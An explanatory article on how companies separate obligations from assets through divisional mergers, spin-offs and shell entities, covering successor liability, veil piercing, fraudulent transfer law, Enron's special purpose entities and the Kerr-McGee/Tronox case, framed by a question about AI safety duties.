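# Divisional mergers, spin-offs and shell companies: how firms shed obligations, and whether AI safety duties could be shed the same way

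## How companies separate obligations from assets, and what the law does about it

A divisional merger is a procedure, available in Texas, Delaware and a few other US states, by which one company divides into two or more and allocates its assets and liabilities among them. It is one of several ways a company can put what it owes in one legal entity and what it owns in another. The entity that owes a debt, or compensation to people the business has injured, then has little to pay with, while the business continues under another name. Energy, chemical, building-materials and consumer-goods companies have tried versions of this, and their creditors have fought them in court for years. Companies that train the most capable AI models have now begun to acquire safety obligations, and at some of them the model work has moved to another company. Whether the obligations could be left with the original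 company depends largely on rules that courts and legislatures made for debts, factories and asbestos.

An obligation here is anything a company is bound to do or pay: a debt, damages for injury, a contract duty, a statutory duty or an undertaking to a regulator. A shell is a legal entity that has obligations but few assets, staff or operations. The operating company is the entity that keeps the business.

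### Why it matters which company owes the obligation

Each company is a separate legal person. It owns property, signs contracts and answers lawsuits in its own name. Its shareholders normally risk only the money they put in, a principle known as limited liability. A shareholder can itself be a company, so a parent company is usually not liable for its subsidiaries' debts. Someone injured by one subsidiary has a claim against that subsidiary, but normally not against its parent or sister companies, however rich they are.

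Before lending to a thinly funded subsidiary, a bank can read its accounts and ask the parent company for a guarantee. A person who was exposed to asbestos at work twenty years ago could not negotiate that protection, which is why injury claimants appear so often in the cases.

### Four ways to make the separation

The simplest method is an asset sale, in which a company sells its factories, patents and brand to a buyer and keeps its debts. Creditors lose nothing if the buyer pays a fair price and the seller keeps the money, but they lose a great deal if the price is low or the seller hands the proceeds to its shareholders and closes.

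In a spin-off, the parent creates a new company, transfers a line of business to it and distributes the new company's shares to the parent's own shareholders. *The Texas Two-Step* (Gleit and Bentley, 2022), a bankruptcy-law article, lists ordinary reasons for doing this: some investors want only one of the businesses, and separate managers can concentrate on each. But the parent also decides which of the two companies takes the old liabilities.

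A special purpose entity is a company, trust or partnership created for one narrow task, such as holding assets or borrowing against them. Its assets and debts are separate from its sponsor's from the start. Lenders to the entity rely on its assets for repayment, and the sponsor hopes never to become liable for its debts.

A divisional merger splits a company in a single legal act, while a spin-off requires many separate transfers. The company files a plan that assigns its assets and liabilities among the resulting entities. According to *Third Party Claims to Divisive Mergers in Texas and Delaware*, a 2025 briefing by the law firm Sidley, contracts can move this way without the consents that an ordinary assignment would need, unless the contract itself covers divisions. This is a real saving for a company with thousands of contracts, even if it isn't trying to escape debts. The procedure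 becomes controversial when the plan gives nearly all the assets to one entity and the injury claims to another, which then files for bankruptcy, a sequence lawyers call a Texas two-step.

### Following the business: successor liability

If the seller has no assets left, a creditor may try to sue whoever now runs the business. Generally, a company that buys another's assets does not take on its liabilities. The Ohio Supreme Court gave the four usual exceptions in *Welco Industries, Inc. v. Applied Companies* (1993). The buyer is liable if it expressly or impliedly agreed to assume the liability, if the transaction is in substance a merger, if the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or if the parties made the deal fraudulently to escape liability.

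Freshfields warns buyers in *Leaving your troubles behind* that conduct can amount to an implied assumption of a liability even where the purchase agreement disclaims it. The exceptions also vary by state. California adds a fifth, for a buyer that continues the seller's product line with no outward sign of new ownership, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Chart Presents State-by-State Policy With Case Citations* (2016). Alaska's supreme court had adopted a broad "continuity of enterprise" exception, which a bill before the Alaska Legislature (2003) was meant to reject because buyers would otherwise face liabilities they had not anticipated and would pay sellers less.

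A sister company with the same owners, managers and customers looks like a mere continuation of the old company. But many courts also ask whether the old company has disappeared, so the operating company can defend itself by pointing to a shell that still exists and still pays some claims. Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements* says the buyer's risk grows when the seller has dissolved or cannot meet the liabilities it kept. This is one reason a careful planner keeps the shell in existence and leaves it some money.

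### Ignoring the boundary: veil piercing and substantive consolidation

When a court pierces the corporate veil, it sets aside limited liability by disregarding the company's separate existence and making the owner pay the company's debts. The tests vary by state, but most require that the owner dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no real independence, and used that domination to commit a fraud or a comparable injustice. Typical evidence includes mixed bank accounts, missing records and a company that never had enough capital. Owning all the shares and appointing the directors is not enough, since parent companies routinely do both.

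In substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of several related companies and treats them as one, so that creditors of a poorer company share in the assets of a richer one. Judges use it sparingly because it hurts the richer company's own creditors. They generally look for companies that ignored their own boundaries so thoroughly that creditors dealt with them as one, or for accounts too tangled to separate sensibly. Gleit and Bentley mention one two-step case in which claimants asked for consolidation.

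Both remedies work best against corporate groups that are careless about keeping their companies separate. A shell that lawyers set up recently, with its own bank account, directors and minutes, gives a creditor little evidence for either remedy, so the argument in modern cases is usually about the movement of the assets.

### Undoing the transfer: fraudulent transfer law

The rule that a debtor may not put property out of its creditors' reach comes from an English statute of 1571. The main version in American state law is a model act, most recently the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act* (2014). The American Bankruptcy Institute (2018) counted 44 states that had enacted the 1984 edition. The federal counterpart is section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code (U.S. Code, *Title 11—Bankruptcy*). Under either the model act or section 548, a creditor can win in two ways.

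One way to undo a transfer is to prove that the debtor made it with actual intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. Direct evidence of intent is rare, so courts infer it from circumstances known as badges of fraud, none of which is conclusive. They include that the transfer went to an insider, that the debtor kept control of the property, that someone had already sued the debtor or threatened to, that the transfer covered substantially all the debtor's assets, and that the debtor became insolvent soon afterwards.

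The word "fraud" is misleading here because hindering or delaying creditors is enough, as the comments to the uniform act stress. The comments cite *Shapiro v. Wilgus*, a 1932 Supreme Court case about a solvent man who moved his assets into a company he wholly owned because a company could enter receivership and an individual could not. In a receivership, a court-appointed manager holds off creditors. The Court accepted that he thought the plan was fair and lawful, but still held the transfer voidable. A claimant today can compare that case with a solvent group that creates a new entity to take it into bankruptcy.

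The same comments contain an answer to this comparison. Entrepreneurs who form a limited liability company in ordinary times do nothing voidable, even though the form makes their ownership interests harder for creditors to seize, because the legislature that created the form must have expected people to use it. But if owners reorganise an existing business that way because they are threatened with personal liability or financial distress, the reorganisation should be voidable, at least without a clear indication that the legislature meant to allow it. A company defending a divisional merger can likewise argue that the legislature authorised the procedure, but it then has to explain why the legislature would have wanted companies to use it after the lawsuits arrived.

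The other route, constructive fraud, requires no bad intent. The creditor must show that the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value and met one of three financial tests: it was insolvent or the transfer made it so, it kept unreasonably small assets for its business, or it was going to incur debts it could not pay. Insolvency here means that debts exceed assets at a fair valuation, with uncertain debts discounted for the chance that they never fall due. Under the uniform act, only creditors whose claims arose before the transfer can rely on insolvency. Later creditors, who may include people injured by a product years after its sale, must use one of the other two tests or prove actual intent.

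The plaintiff needs to prove either case only on the balance of probabilities, but Gleit and Bentley describe actual fraud as a high bar in federal court because plaintiffs must plead it with particularity. The uniform act's drafters think such a requirement is inappropriate for a claim that need not resemble ordinary fraud.

Claims to undo a transfer have short time limits. Section 548 covers transfers made within two years before the bankruptcy filing. The uniform act allows four years from the transfer or, for actual intent only, one year from when the claimant could reasonably have discovered it, if that is later. Texas has the same periods (Texas Business and Commerce Code, *Extinguishment of Cause of Action*). A bankruptcy trustee can also bring the state-law claim, so the longer period is often available in bankruptcy too (*Fraudulent Transfer State Law Survey Chart*).

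A creditor who successfully challenges a transfer can recover from whoever received the property, up to the value of the property or the amount of the claim, whichever is less. In the drafters' example, a debtor who owes a creditor $80 gives away property worth $100. The creditor recovers $80 and the recipient keeps the other $20. In bankruptcy, the individual creditor's claim no longer limits the recovery. A recipient who paid fair value in good faith has a defence.

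### Who counts as a creditor

These rules protect creditors, meaning anyone with a right to payment. That includes a person with an injury claim that no court has yet decided and a government that is owed a fine. But under the U.S. Code's bankruptcy definitions, a right to a court order compelling a company to perform a duty is a claim only if breaching the duty also creates a right to payment. A regulator that wants a company to keep filing reports, or a town that wants a factory to keep testing its water, may therefore have no claim until a failure to do so creates a right to payment.

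The Supreme Court addressed that boundary in *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985). Ohio had an injunction requiring William Kovacs to clean up a hazardous waste site, and argued that this duty was not a debt. The Court held that it was a debt, which bankruptcy could discharge, because a receiver had by then taken over the site and the state wanted only money from Kovacs. Someone who is owed a debt can therefore sue to undo a fraudulent transfer, but the debt may be discharged in bankruptcy. A pure duty to act can't be discharged, but the party it is owed to can't bring a fraudulent transfer suit.

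### An invented example

Suppose a manufacturer, Calder, has $10bn of assets, no ordinary debts, and injury claims that it expects to cost $4bn, so its owners' stake is worth $6bn. Calder moves $9.5bn of assets to a sister company under the same parent and keeps $0.5bn along with all the claims. Calder is now the shell, and its sister is the operating company. How much claimants receive depends on whether the operating company has signed a funding agreement, a contract to pay the shell's obligations in full or up to a cap.

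| Funding agreement | Claimants collect without challenging the split | Share of the $4bn | Shortfall | Owners' stake if nobody sues over the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5bn | 12.5% | $3.5bn | $9.5bn |
| Capped at $2bn | $2.5bn | 62.5% | $1.5bn | $7.5bn |
| Uncapped | $4bn | 100% | None | $6bn |

With no agreement, the split gives the owners $3.5bn that would have gone to injured people. The claimants have a strong constructive fraud case because Calder got nothing for $9.5bn of property and became insolvent by giving it away. If they win, they recover the $3.5bn from the operating company, which keeps the remaining $6bn. Apart from legal costs, everyone is then in the same financial position as before the split.

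Claimants do have to sue in time. If claims fall due at $100m a year, Calder can pay them in full for five years, so no claimant goes unpaid during that time. But the four-year limit on constructive fraud claims expires a year before Calder runs out of cash. After that, claimants would have to prove actual intent and persuade a court that they could not reasonably have discovered the problem earlier.

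The $2bn cap reduces the damage, but Calder has still exchanged $9.5bn for much less and still cannot pay, so the analysis is the same. A higher cap is harder to challenge. Suppose the operating company promises up to $9.5bn, the full value of what it received. On the day of the split, that comfortably covers the $4bn of expected claims, so Calder is solvent and a constructive fraud suit probably fails. Ten years later, the claims turn out to total $12bn and the operating business has grown to $15bn. An undivided Calder would have had $15.5bn and paid everyone, but the divided one pays only $10bn. According to Gleit and Bentley, claimants in the real two-step cases objected that a fixed contract right had replaced a business that tended to grow. The parent companies insisted that their agreements had no cap.

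In theory, an uncapped agreement lets claimants recover in full. Courts have often treated a promise to pay as value, and this one makes the shell solvent. But the promise is usually unsecured, so its value depends on what the operating company is worth when the claims come due. If the operating company first pays $8bn in dividends to its parent, it has $1.5bn left, and the claimants collect $2bn in all unless they can undo the dividends as a separate voidable transfer. The terms of the agreement also matter. Claimants' committees have complained that only the shell could enforce the agreements, and Gleit and Bentley note that the promise to fund a trust for claimants took effect only if the court approved a plan protecting the parent from lawsuits.

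### When the shell files for bankruptcy

Most American companies that want to survive bankruptcy use chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. The company, now called the debtor, normally keeps control of its business while it negotiates a plan for paying its creditors. A plan confirmed by the court binds even creditors who voted against it.

A bankruptcy filing triggers the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits against the debtor. If Calder's shell files, its claimants cannot take their cases to a jury. The stay does not automatically cover the operating company, so the shell asks the court to extend it. Courts granted this request in all five two-steps that Gleit and Bentley studied. Control of the fraudulent transfer claim also passes to the debtor, so the shell must decide whether to sue its own sister company. If it will not, a committee of claimants can ask the court for permission to sue in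 its place.

Section 524(g) allows a bankruptcy plan for asbestos claims to set up a trust that pays present and future claimants. In return, the court bars them from suing the debtor or others who fund the trust. The plan needs the support of 75 per cent of current claimants and of a court-appointed representative for people who have not yet fallen ill. Gleit and Bentley think the vote protects claimants and that future victims benefit, because earlier claimants might otherwise take all the money. Critics reply that the bargaining is unequal from the start, because the operating company gets protection from lawsuits without entering bankruptcy itself.

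Claimants can also ask the court to dismiss the chapter 11 case for "cause". Courts treat a filing made in bad faith as cause, but they disagree on whether good faith requires financial distress, as the Bestwall and Johnson & Johnson cases later showed. A generous funding agreement is the best defence a shell like Calder's has against a fraudulent transfer suit, but it also makes it harder to explain why a company that can pay all its claims needs a bankruptcy court.

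## Enron's special purpose entities

Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Less than seven weeks earlier it had announced a $544m charge on its dealings with a partnership that its chief financial officer had created and managed. For four years Enron had kept debts and losses out of its published accounts by placing them in special purpose entities, a few of which caused its collapse. Congressional tax staff counted 3,500 domestic and offshore entities that Enron had formed, 441 of them in the Cayman Islands, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

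William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, joined Enron's board that autumn to lead an investigation. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) reconstructs the main transactions from documents and interviews. The investigators could not compel anyone to testify. The chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, answered few questions, and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, withheld some of its working papers. Herbert Winokur had been a director throughout, so he took no part in the findings about the board.

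Enron's new businesses needed large investments that would produce little cash for years. Borrowing more would have threatened the credit rating its energy trading depended on, and issuing new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. A separate entity could borrow the money instead, as long as Enron did not have to consolidate it, meaning include its assets and debts in the group's accounts. This is accounting consolidation, which is different from the substantive consolidation that a bankruptcy court can order.

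### The 3 per cent rule and Chewco

Accountants presumed that a company should consolidate an entity it had sponsored unless an independent owner had invested at least 3 per cent of the entity's capital, kept that money at risk throughout, and controlled the entity. The other 97 per cent could be debt, and the sponsor could guarantee it. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, regarded 3 per cent as a minimum and said that some entities would need more.

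Enron first broke the rule with a partnership called Chewco. Since 1993 Enron had shared a $500m investment partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees. They controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy CalPERS out for $383m and needed a new partner to keep the debt off. Fastow's subordinate Michael Kopper set up Chewco to replace CalPERS.

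Chewco needed about $11.5m of outside equity and could not find an investor. Its money came from three places:

- Barclays lent it $240m, which Enron guaranteed.
- JEDI, the partnership it was buying into, advanced it $132m.
- Kopper put in about $125,000, and Barclays provided the remaining $11.4m of "equity" through two companies above Chewco.

The papers for the $11.4m used the terms "certificates" and "yield" instead of "notes" and "interest", so Barclays could call the money a loan while Enron called it equity. This was not unusual at the time. But Barclays demanded $6.6m of cash as security, which JEDI supplied on the day of closing, so more than half of the supposed equity was never at risk. Chewco therefore failed the test from the start, which meant that JEDI failed too. Enron and Andersen did not acknowledge this until November 2001.

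Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the cause was carelessness or self-interest, because Kopper and the accountants declined to explain. Enron had a strong incentive to meet the accounting rules. If it had found $11.5m of real outside money and an owner independent enough to satisfy the control test, it could have kept JEDI's hundreds of millions of dollars of debt off its books while still guaranteeing the $240m loan. Kopper, who worked for Enron, and a friend received more than $10m when Enron bought Chewco's interest in 2001.

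### How a Raptor hedge worked

In 1999 Enron's board allowed Fastow to run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would do business with Enron. The directors knew about the conflict of interest and relied on internal reviews to contain it. The most harmful deals were hedges, but some were sales. In late 1999 Enron sold the partnerships interests in seven assets around the end of reporting periods, then bought five of them back.

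Enron held large stakes in other companies and had to record falls in their value as losses. In 2000 it created four entities, known as the Raptors, to hedge those stakes. A hedge is a contract with an outsider who agrees, for a price, to bear the loss if an investment falls in value.

1. Enron set up a company called Talon in April 2000 and gave it Enron shares, and rights to receive more, with a market value of about $537m, plus a $50m promissory note. Talon could not sell or hedge the shares for three years, so the parties valued them about 35 per cent below the market price. Talon gave Enron a $400m note in return.
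2. LJM2 invested $30m in cash, which served as the outside equity.
3. Enron paid Talon $41m for an option to sell it 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each, when the market price was $68. In effect, Enron was betting that its own shares would fall sharply. The two sides cancelled the option early, in August, and Talon paid LJM2 $41m. LJM2 had now recovered more than it had invested, but on paper its $30m was still at risk.
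4. Talon then signed swaps covering about $734m of Enron's investments. It would receive any gains and pay Enron for any losses.
5. When the investments fell, Enron recorded what Talon owed it as income, which cancelled out the loss.

Enron calculated that Talon could absorb about $217m of losses, made up of LJM2's $30m and the $187m difference between the market value of the shares and their discounted value. If the investments lost $200m and Enron's share price did not move, Talon could just cover the loss. If the shares also fell by 20 per cent, they would be worth $107m less, so Talon could cover only $110m and Enron would bear the other $90m. Even a full payment would have come mostly from shares that Enron had supplied. Notes from the board's finance committee meeting of May 2000 include the line "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility" (P&L means profit and loss).

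Enron also backdated many of its swaps with Talon. Fastow signed the swaps for Talon, and Enron's chief accounting officer signed for Enron. They dated them 3 August, although the parties agreed many of them only in mid-September. Shares of Avici Systems, one of the companies Enron had invested in, reached their highest price ever, $162.50, on 3 August and had fallen to about $95 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75m of losses that had already happened. LJM2 already had its money back, so it had little reason to object.

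Raptor III was even weaker, because its main asset was stock in New Power, the same company whose stock it was meant to hedge. New Power went public in October 2000 at $21 a share and was trading below $10 by mid-November. As the price fell, Raptor III owed Enron more and had less to pay it with.

By December both Raptor I and Raptor III owed more than they had. Enron arranged for the four Raptors to guarantee one another for 45 days, which got it past the end of the year. In March 2001 it promised them up to 30 million more of its own shares. This cut the loss Enron had to report for that quarter from $504m to $36.6m, but the plan depended on its share price recovering. The price kept falling, and Enron closed the Raptors in September. The $544m charge followed in October, along with a $1.2bn cut in shareholders' equity, most of which corrected a separate accounting error over the shares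 given to the Raptors.

### The restatement and the investigators' findings

In November 2001 Enron retroactively consolidated Chewco, JEDI and an LJM1 subsidiary. The third column of this table shows the effect of those entities alone, as Powers and colleagues reported it. The fourth shows the reductions that Enron (2001) announced on 8 November, which also included corrections its auditors had proposed in earlier years.

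| Year | Net income first reported | Cut from consolidating the entities | Total cut Enron announced | Debt added to the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105m | $28m | $96m | $711m |
| 1998 | $703m | $133m | $113m | $561m |
| 1999 | $893m | $248m | $250m | $685m |
| 2000 | $979m | $99m | $132m | $628m |

The debt figures are what Enron should have shown in each year, so they should not be added together. Through the third quarter of 2001, the announced changes totalled $586m, about 20 per cent of the net income Enron had reported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*.

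These figures leave out most of the effect of the Raptors. Powers and colleagues estimated that the hedging deals inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1bn between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. The Raptors accounted for $532m of the $650m in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. Fastow personally made at least $30m from the partnerships. Enron disclosed that the LJM partnerships existed and described some of the deals, but too obscurely for readers to understand them. Andersen charged $5.7m for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, on top of its audit fees.

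The bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Neal Batson, to investigate the special purpose entities. In the last of his four reports, filed in November 2003, he concluded that Enron's former chief executives Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling had breached their duty to supervise several of the entities. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable* reported his view that Lay, Enron's lawyers and its accountants should be liable to the company. An examiner's conclusions are not binding, but Batson's gave the bankrupt company grounds for lawsuits.

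### Accounting and disclosure after Enron

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, replaced the 3 per cent test in 2003. Its new rule covered "variable interest entities", which include those with too little equity to support themselves. Equity below 10 per cent was presumed to be too little. The company that would bear most of such an entity's expected losses, or receive most of its expected gains, had to consolidate it. Enron would almost certainly have had to consolidate Talon under this rule, and its gains from Talon would have disappeared from its accounts. Banks still kept large securitisation vehicles off their books under an exemption, which the board removed after the 2008 financial crisis. It also changed the test, so a company must now consolidate an entity if it has both power over the entity's most important activities and a significant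 share of its losses or gains.

In Section 401(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress told the SEC to make public companies disclose off-balance-sheet arrangements that could materially affect their finances, including contingent obligations such as guarantees.

Both reforms deal with concealment, which was Enron's main offence. Enron still bore the obligations it left out of its accounts. It had guaranteed Chewco's bank loan, and it suffered the investment losses whenever a Raptor could not pay. Lenders and shareholders lost money because they had relied on false figures. In a Texas two-step, by contrast, the company moves its injury claims openly, and the operating company no longer owes them directly. Better accounts would not help the claimants much. They usually know which company has their claims, and a parent that owns both halves can publish the same consolidated balance sheet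 the day before and the day after the split. The claimants need a way to reach the assets, so fraudulent transfer law matters much more than accounting in the later cases.

### Prosecutions and payments by the banks

The U.S. Department of Justice listed the Powers committee's report among the sources for its criminal complaint against Fastow. Kopper pleaded guilty in 2002 and Fastow in 2004, and Fastow received a six-year sentence. A jury convicted Lay and Skilling in 2006. Lay died before sentencing, so the judge vacated his conviction. Skilling's 24-year sentence was later cut to 14 years. Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice for destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned that verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had given up auditing.

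Banks that had financed Enron's structures paid shareholders far more than Enron's executives could. In 2005 Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and the Canadian bank CIBC each agreed to pay between $2bn and $2.4bn. Other banks refused to settle, and in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that shareholders could not sue them as a class because the banks had owed shareholders no duty to disclose what Enron was hiding.

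Enron's creditors had a separate way to recover money, because the bankrupt company could sue the banks itself. It also objected to the banks' claims against it, including those that investors had since bought. In May 2004 the bankruptcy judge, citing Batson's findings, valued one group of these purchased claims at zero for voting on the bankruptcy plan. The investors could have asked him to reconsider if they had posted $350m as security for Enron's claims against Citibank, but they did not. Citigroup settled with the estate for $1.66bn in 2008.

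### The plan: 70 per cent separate, 30 per cent pooled

Enron Corp. and its subsidiaries also owed money to one another, and their creditors disagreed about whether each company should pay only its own creditors or all the assets should go into one pool. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2004) records evidence for both positions. Each company had its own books and could list its own assets and debts. But nearly all of them shared a cash system and had overlapping officers. Only the parent had a credit rating, and creditors generally saw only the group's accounts.

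Members of the creditors' committee favoured everything from no pooling to complete pooling. An examiner representing creditors of Enron North America, the main trading subsidiary, proposed 10 per cent pooled and 90 per cent separate. The parties eventually settled on 30 per cent pooled and 70 per cent separate. Suppose a creditor would collect 30 cents on the dollar if every company paid its own debts and 20 cents if they all shared one pool. Under the settlement, it would receive 27 cents (70 per cent of 30 plus 30 per cent of 20).

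A bank that had lent to a subsidiary with the parent's guarantee could claim against both companies, but the guarantee would be worth nothing if the companies were pooled. The compromise therefore counted guarantee claims at half their value in the pooled part of the formula. It counted debts between Enron companies only in the part that treated each company separately.

The judge, Arthur Gonzalez, described the 30 per cent figure as a negotiated settlement of many disputes, not as the probability that he would have ordered pooling. He noted that accountants could have untangled the companies' accounts with enough time and money. Creditors who wanted full pooling therefore had to accept much less, even though investigators had found many of the group's transactions to be fraudulent or misstated. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron May Repay Half of Amount It Promised* (2004) reported that most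 creditors could expect about 20 cents on the dollar. Enron left bankruptcy in November 2004, and a new board renamed it Enron Creditors Recovery Corp. and sold what remained.

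## Spin-offs that left old liabilities behind: Tronox and Chemours

While Enron only hid its debts, Kerr-McGee, an Oklahoma energy company, tried to get rid of its oldest obligations. It began in 1929 as an oil explorer and later moved into uranium mining on Navajo land, wood treatment with creosote, petrol stations and rocket-fuel chemicals. By 2005 only two businesses remained: oil and gas, and the manufacture of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and paper. Kerr-McGee was still responsible for pollution from the businesses it had left. It had more than 2,700 environmental sites in 47 states and was spending over $160m a year cleaning them up. In six years it had settled about 15,000 injury claims over creosote, and another 9,450 were pending.

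### How the oil business left

Most of what the public knows about the split comes from *Memorandum of Opinion, After Trial* (Gropper, 2013), a bankruptcy judge's decision. In 2005 Kerr-McGee's oil business made an operating profit of about $1.8bn and its pigment business made $106m. Oil companies were merging at the time, but the old liabilities put buyers off. Anadarko, another oil company, considered buying Kerr-McGee in 2002 but decided against it after concluding that clean-up costs took up most of Kerr-McGee's free cash flow and would continue for at least 30 years.

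From 2000 the investment bank Lehman Brothers advised Kerr-McGee on separating its oil and chemicals businesses. Lehman said a spin-off could free the oil business from the old liabilities, while selling the chemicals business might not free it completely. At the end of 2002 Kerr-McGee created a new holding company and transferred its oil and gas subsidiaries to it for no payment. The original company kept the pigment business and the liabilities of every business the group had closed. Creditors had little reason to notice, because the annual report mentioned the change only briefly and the group kept paying for clean-up from a common pool of cash.

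In 2005 the group's lawyers drew up the agreements that divided the assets and liabilities, and dated them 31 December 2002. While they were drafting, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded $179m for a polluted site in New Jersey. The lawyers then added a clause requiring the chemicals company to reimburse the oil company for any old liabilities the oil company had to pay.

In November 2005 Kerr-McGee sold the public shares in the chemicals group, by then called Tronox. Tronox also borrowed $550m, paid its parent about $762m from the loans and the share sale, and kept $40m in cash. Kerr-McGee completed the spin-off on 30 March 2006 by giving its remaining Tronox shares to its own shareholders. Anadarko bought Kerr-McGee that August for about $18bn, and Kerr-McGee's chief executive, Luke Corbett, made $60m on his shares and options.

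Contracts protected the investors who held about $2bn of Kerr-McGee's bonds, but creosote victims and the governments responsible for polluted land had no such contracts. The bond contracts barred the company from giving away substantially all of its assets unless the recipient also took over the bonds. Kerr-McGee therefore moved that debt to the new holding company, at a cost of about $22m in fees and expenses, and told the bondholders' trustees that substantially all of the old company's assets had moved too.

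Kerr-McGee offered the chemicals business to outside buyers, but only if they took every old liability. Ineos, a chemicals group, was willing to bid $1.2bn without the liabilities and $300m with them. The private equity firm Apollo offered $1.6bn but excluded the wood-treatment liabilities. Its last offer was $1.3bn, with up to $500m of indemnities from Kerr-McGee.

### Three years as an independent company

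Tronox was short of money almost immediately. It spent about $90m a year on the old sites, far less than Kerr-McGee had, and the head of its clean-up division later admitted that the company was putting off work. Even this lower spending took 56 per cent of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2006, and 95 per cent in 2007. Its plans relied on selling land in Nevada for $515m, but the land was covered with ponds of chemical waste. The buyer could withdraw for $2m, and did so in January 2007.

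Kerr-McGee had promised Tronox up to $100m towards clean-up over seven years. It would pay only half the cost, and only after Tronox had spent $200,000 more than its existing reserve at a site. Tronox seldom had the cash to qualify and had collected less than $5m by March 2009.

Tronox filed for chapter 11 on 12 January 2009, during the financial crisis. Its secured lenders pushed for a quick sale at a price that would have repaid them and left almost nothing for anyone else. Some holders of Tronox's unsecured notes agreed to finance a reorganisation instead, once the environmental agencies and injury claimants had accepted some cash and the proceeds of a lawsuit against Kerr-McGee. Ordinary commercial creditors took shares in the reorganised company, which they expected to repay 58 to 78 per cent of what they were owed. Nobody estimated how much the environmental and injury creditors would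 recover.

### The evidence of intent

A litigation trust brought the case for the federal government, eleven states, the Navajo Nation and the injury claimants. By 2005 the prospectus for Tronox's shares disclosed its old liabilities, and the EPA knew about the plan. Judge Gropper held that this disclosure was no defence if Kerr-McGee had meant to hinder and delay its creditors, relying partly on *Shapiro v. Wilgus*.

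Corbett first testified that the liabilities had played no part in the decision to separate the businesses, then conceded that he had considered them. The documents were harder to explain:

- In 2001 Lehman proposed dividing the liabilities in proportion to the value of each business. Corbett, the finance chief and the general counsel rejected this and assigned all of them to chemicals.
- Lawyers worked on 96 separate days researching lawsuits over other failed spin-offs.
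- In July 2005 the finance chief told Lehman to delete from a board presentation a warning that the separation would be complicated if there was a bankruptcy.
- After Kerr-McGee had promised the Justice Department that it would preserve documents, Corbett and the finance chief retired and had their files destroyed.

Gropper also gave weight to Kerr-McGee's inability to produce any analysis, made at the time, of whether Tronox could pay the liabilities, even though Kerr-McGee's management was sophisticated and had taken advice on fraudulent transfer. The familiar badges of fraud supported the same conclusion, since the recipient was an affiliate, Kerr-McGee kept control, the company already faced claims, and the transfer covered substantially all of its assets.

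Kerr-McGee's best defence was that investors undervalued a company that combined oil with pigments. Gropper accepted this as a sound reason to separate the businesses. In his view, Kerr-McGee also had to justify how it structured the transfer, and it never offered a business reason for leaving the pigment business with all the old liabilities, including those from uranium mines and petrol stations.

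He distinguished *Lippe v. Bairnco* (2003), which Kerr-McGee relied on. In that case Keene, a company facing asbestos claims, had sold businesses for fair prices and kept the cash within its creditors' reach. Its lawyers had advised against a spin-off for no payment unless the board believed Keene's remaining assets would cover all its liabilities, and Keene did not go ahead with one. But in a 2008 case about the mining company ASARCO, a federal court in Texas found intent to hinder creditors even though the parent had paid reasonably equivalent value.

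### Price and solvency

Constructive fraud was easier to prove, because Kerr-McGee barely disputed that the Tronox companies had given up far more than they received. The trust's expert, Jack Williams, valued what they gave up and what they received at the time of the share sale.

| What the Tronox companies gave up or took on | Value | What they received | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas business | $15.8bn | Release from the bonds | $2.0bn |
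| Cash paid to Kerr-McGee | $0.8bn | Pigment assets in Australia | $0.3bn |
| Unfunded retiree benefits | $0.2bn | Prepaid insurance | $0.1bn |
| Chemical battery business | $0.1bn | Promised help with clean-up and other indemnities | $0.1bn |

Williams put the totals at about $17bn and $2.6bn, and the net loss at $14.5bn. He counted the $100m clean-up promise at face value, although Gropper considered it largely illusory.

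Gropper also found that Tronox was insolvent and undercapitalised. The chemicals business had used $168m more cash than it generated between January 2002 and September 2005, before it took on $550m of debt. Its projections depended on the Nevada land sale. Kerr-McGee had an outside opinion that Tronox was solvent, but the firm that wrote it had accepted Kerr-McGee's figure for the uncertain liabilities without checking it. The auditors had considered only whether Tronox would survive for a year.

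Kerr-McGee also argued that market evidence showed Tronox was solvent, since investors had bought its shares and unsecured notes and Apollo had bid more than a billion dollars. According to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, in *New York Bankruptcy Court Awards Billions in Damages Arising from Corporate Spin-Off* (2013), courts had increasingly been relying on such evidence, and Gropper departed from the trend. He had good reasons to do so. Apollo and Kerr-McGee never agreed terms, and Apollo wanted protection from the liabilities. Ineos's two prices implied that the liabilities reduced the value of the business by $900m.

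### The four-year limit

Kerr-McGee's strongest technical defence was that it had moved the oil business out more than six years before the bankruptcy, while Oklahoma allowed four years to challenge a transfer. The invented Calder example raised the same problem. Gropper treated the 2002 transfer, the 2005 agreements and the 2006 distribution as a single plan, and counted the time limit from its later stages. He reasoned that otherwise a company could quietly move its assets, pay creditors from the group's cash for four years and then complete the split. The federal government also had its own, longer time limit, which Kerr-McGee had agreed to extend.

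### From $14.5bn to $5.15bn

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Bankruptcy Court Rules that Spinoff Was a Fraudulent Transfer*, Gropper's damages range was $5.1bn to $14.5bn. The upper figure is the value the Tronox companies lost. Gropper had already ruled that the recovery could exceed the creditors' unpaid claims.

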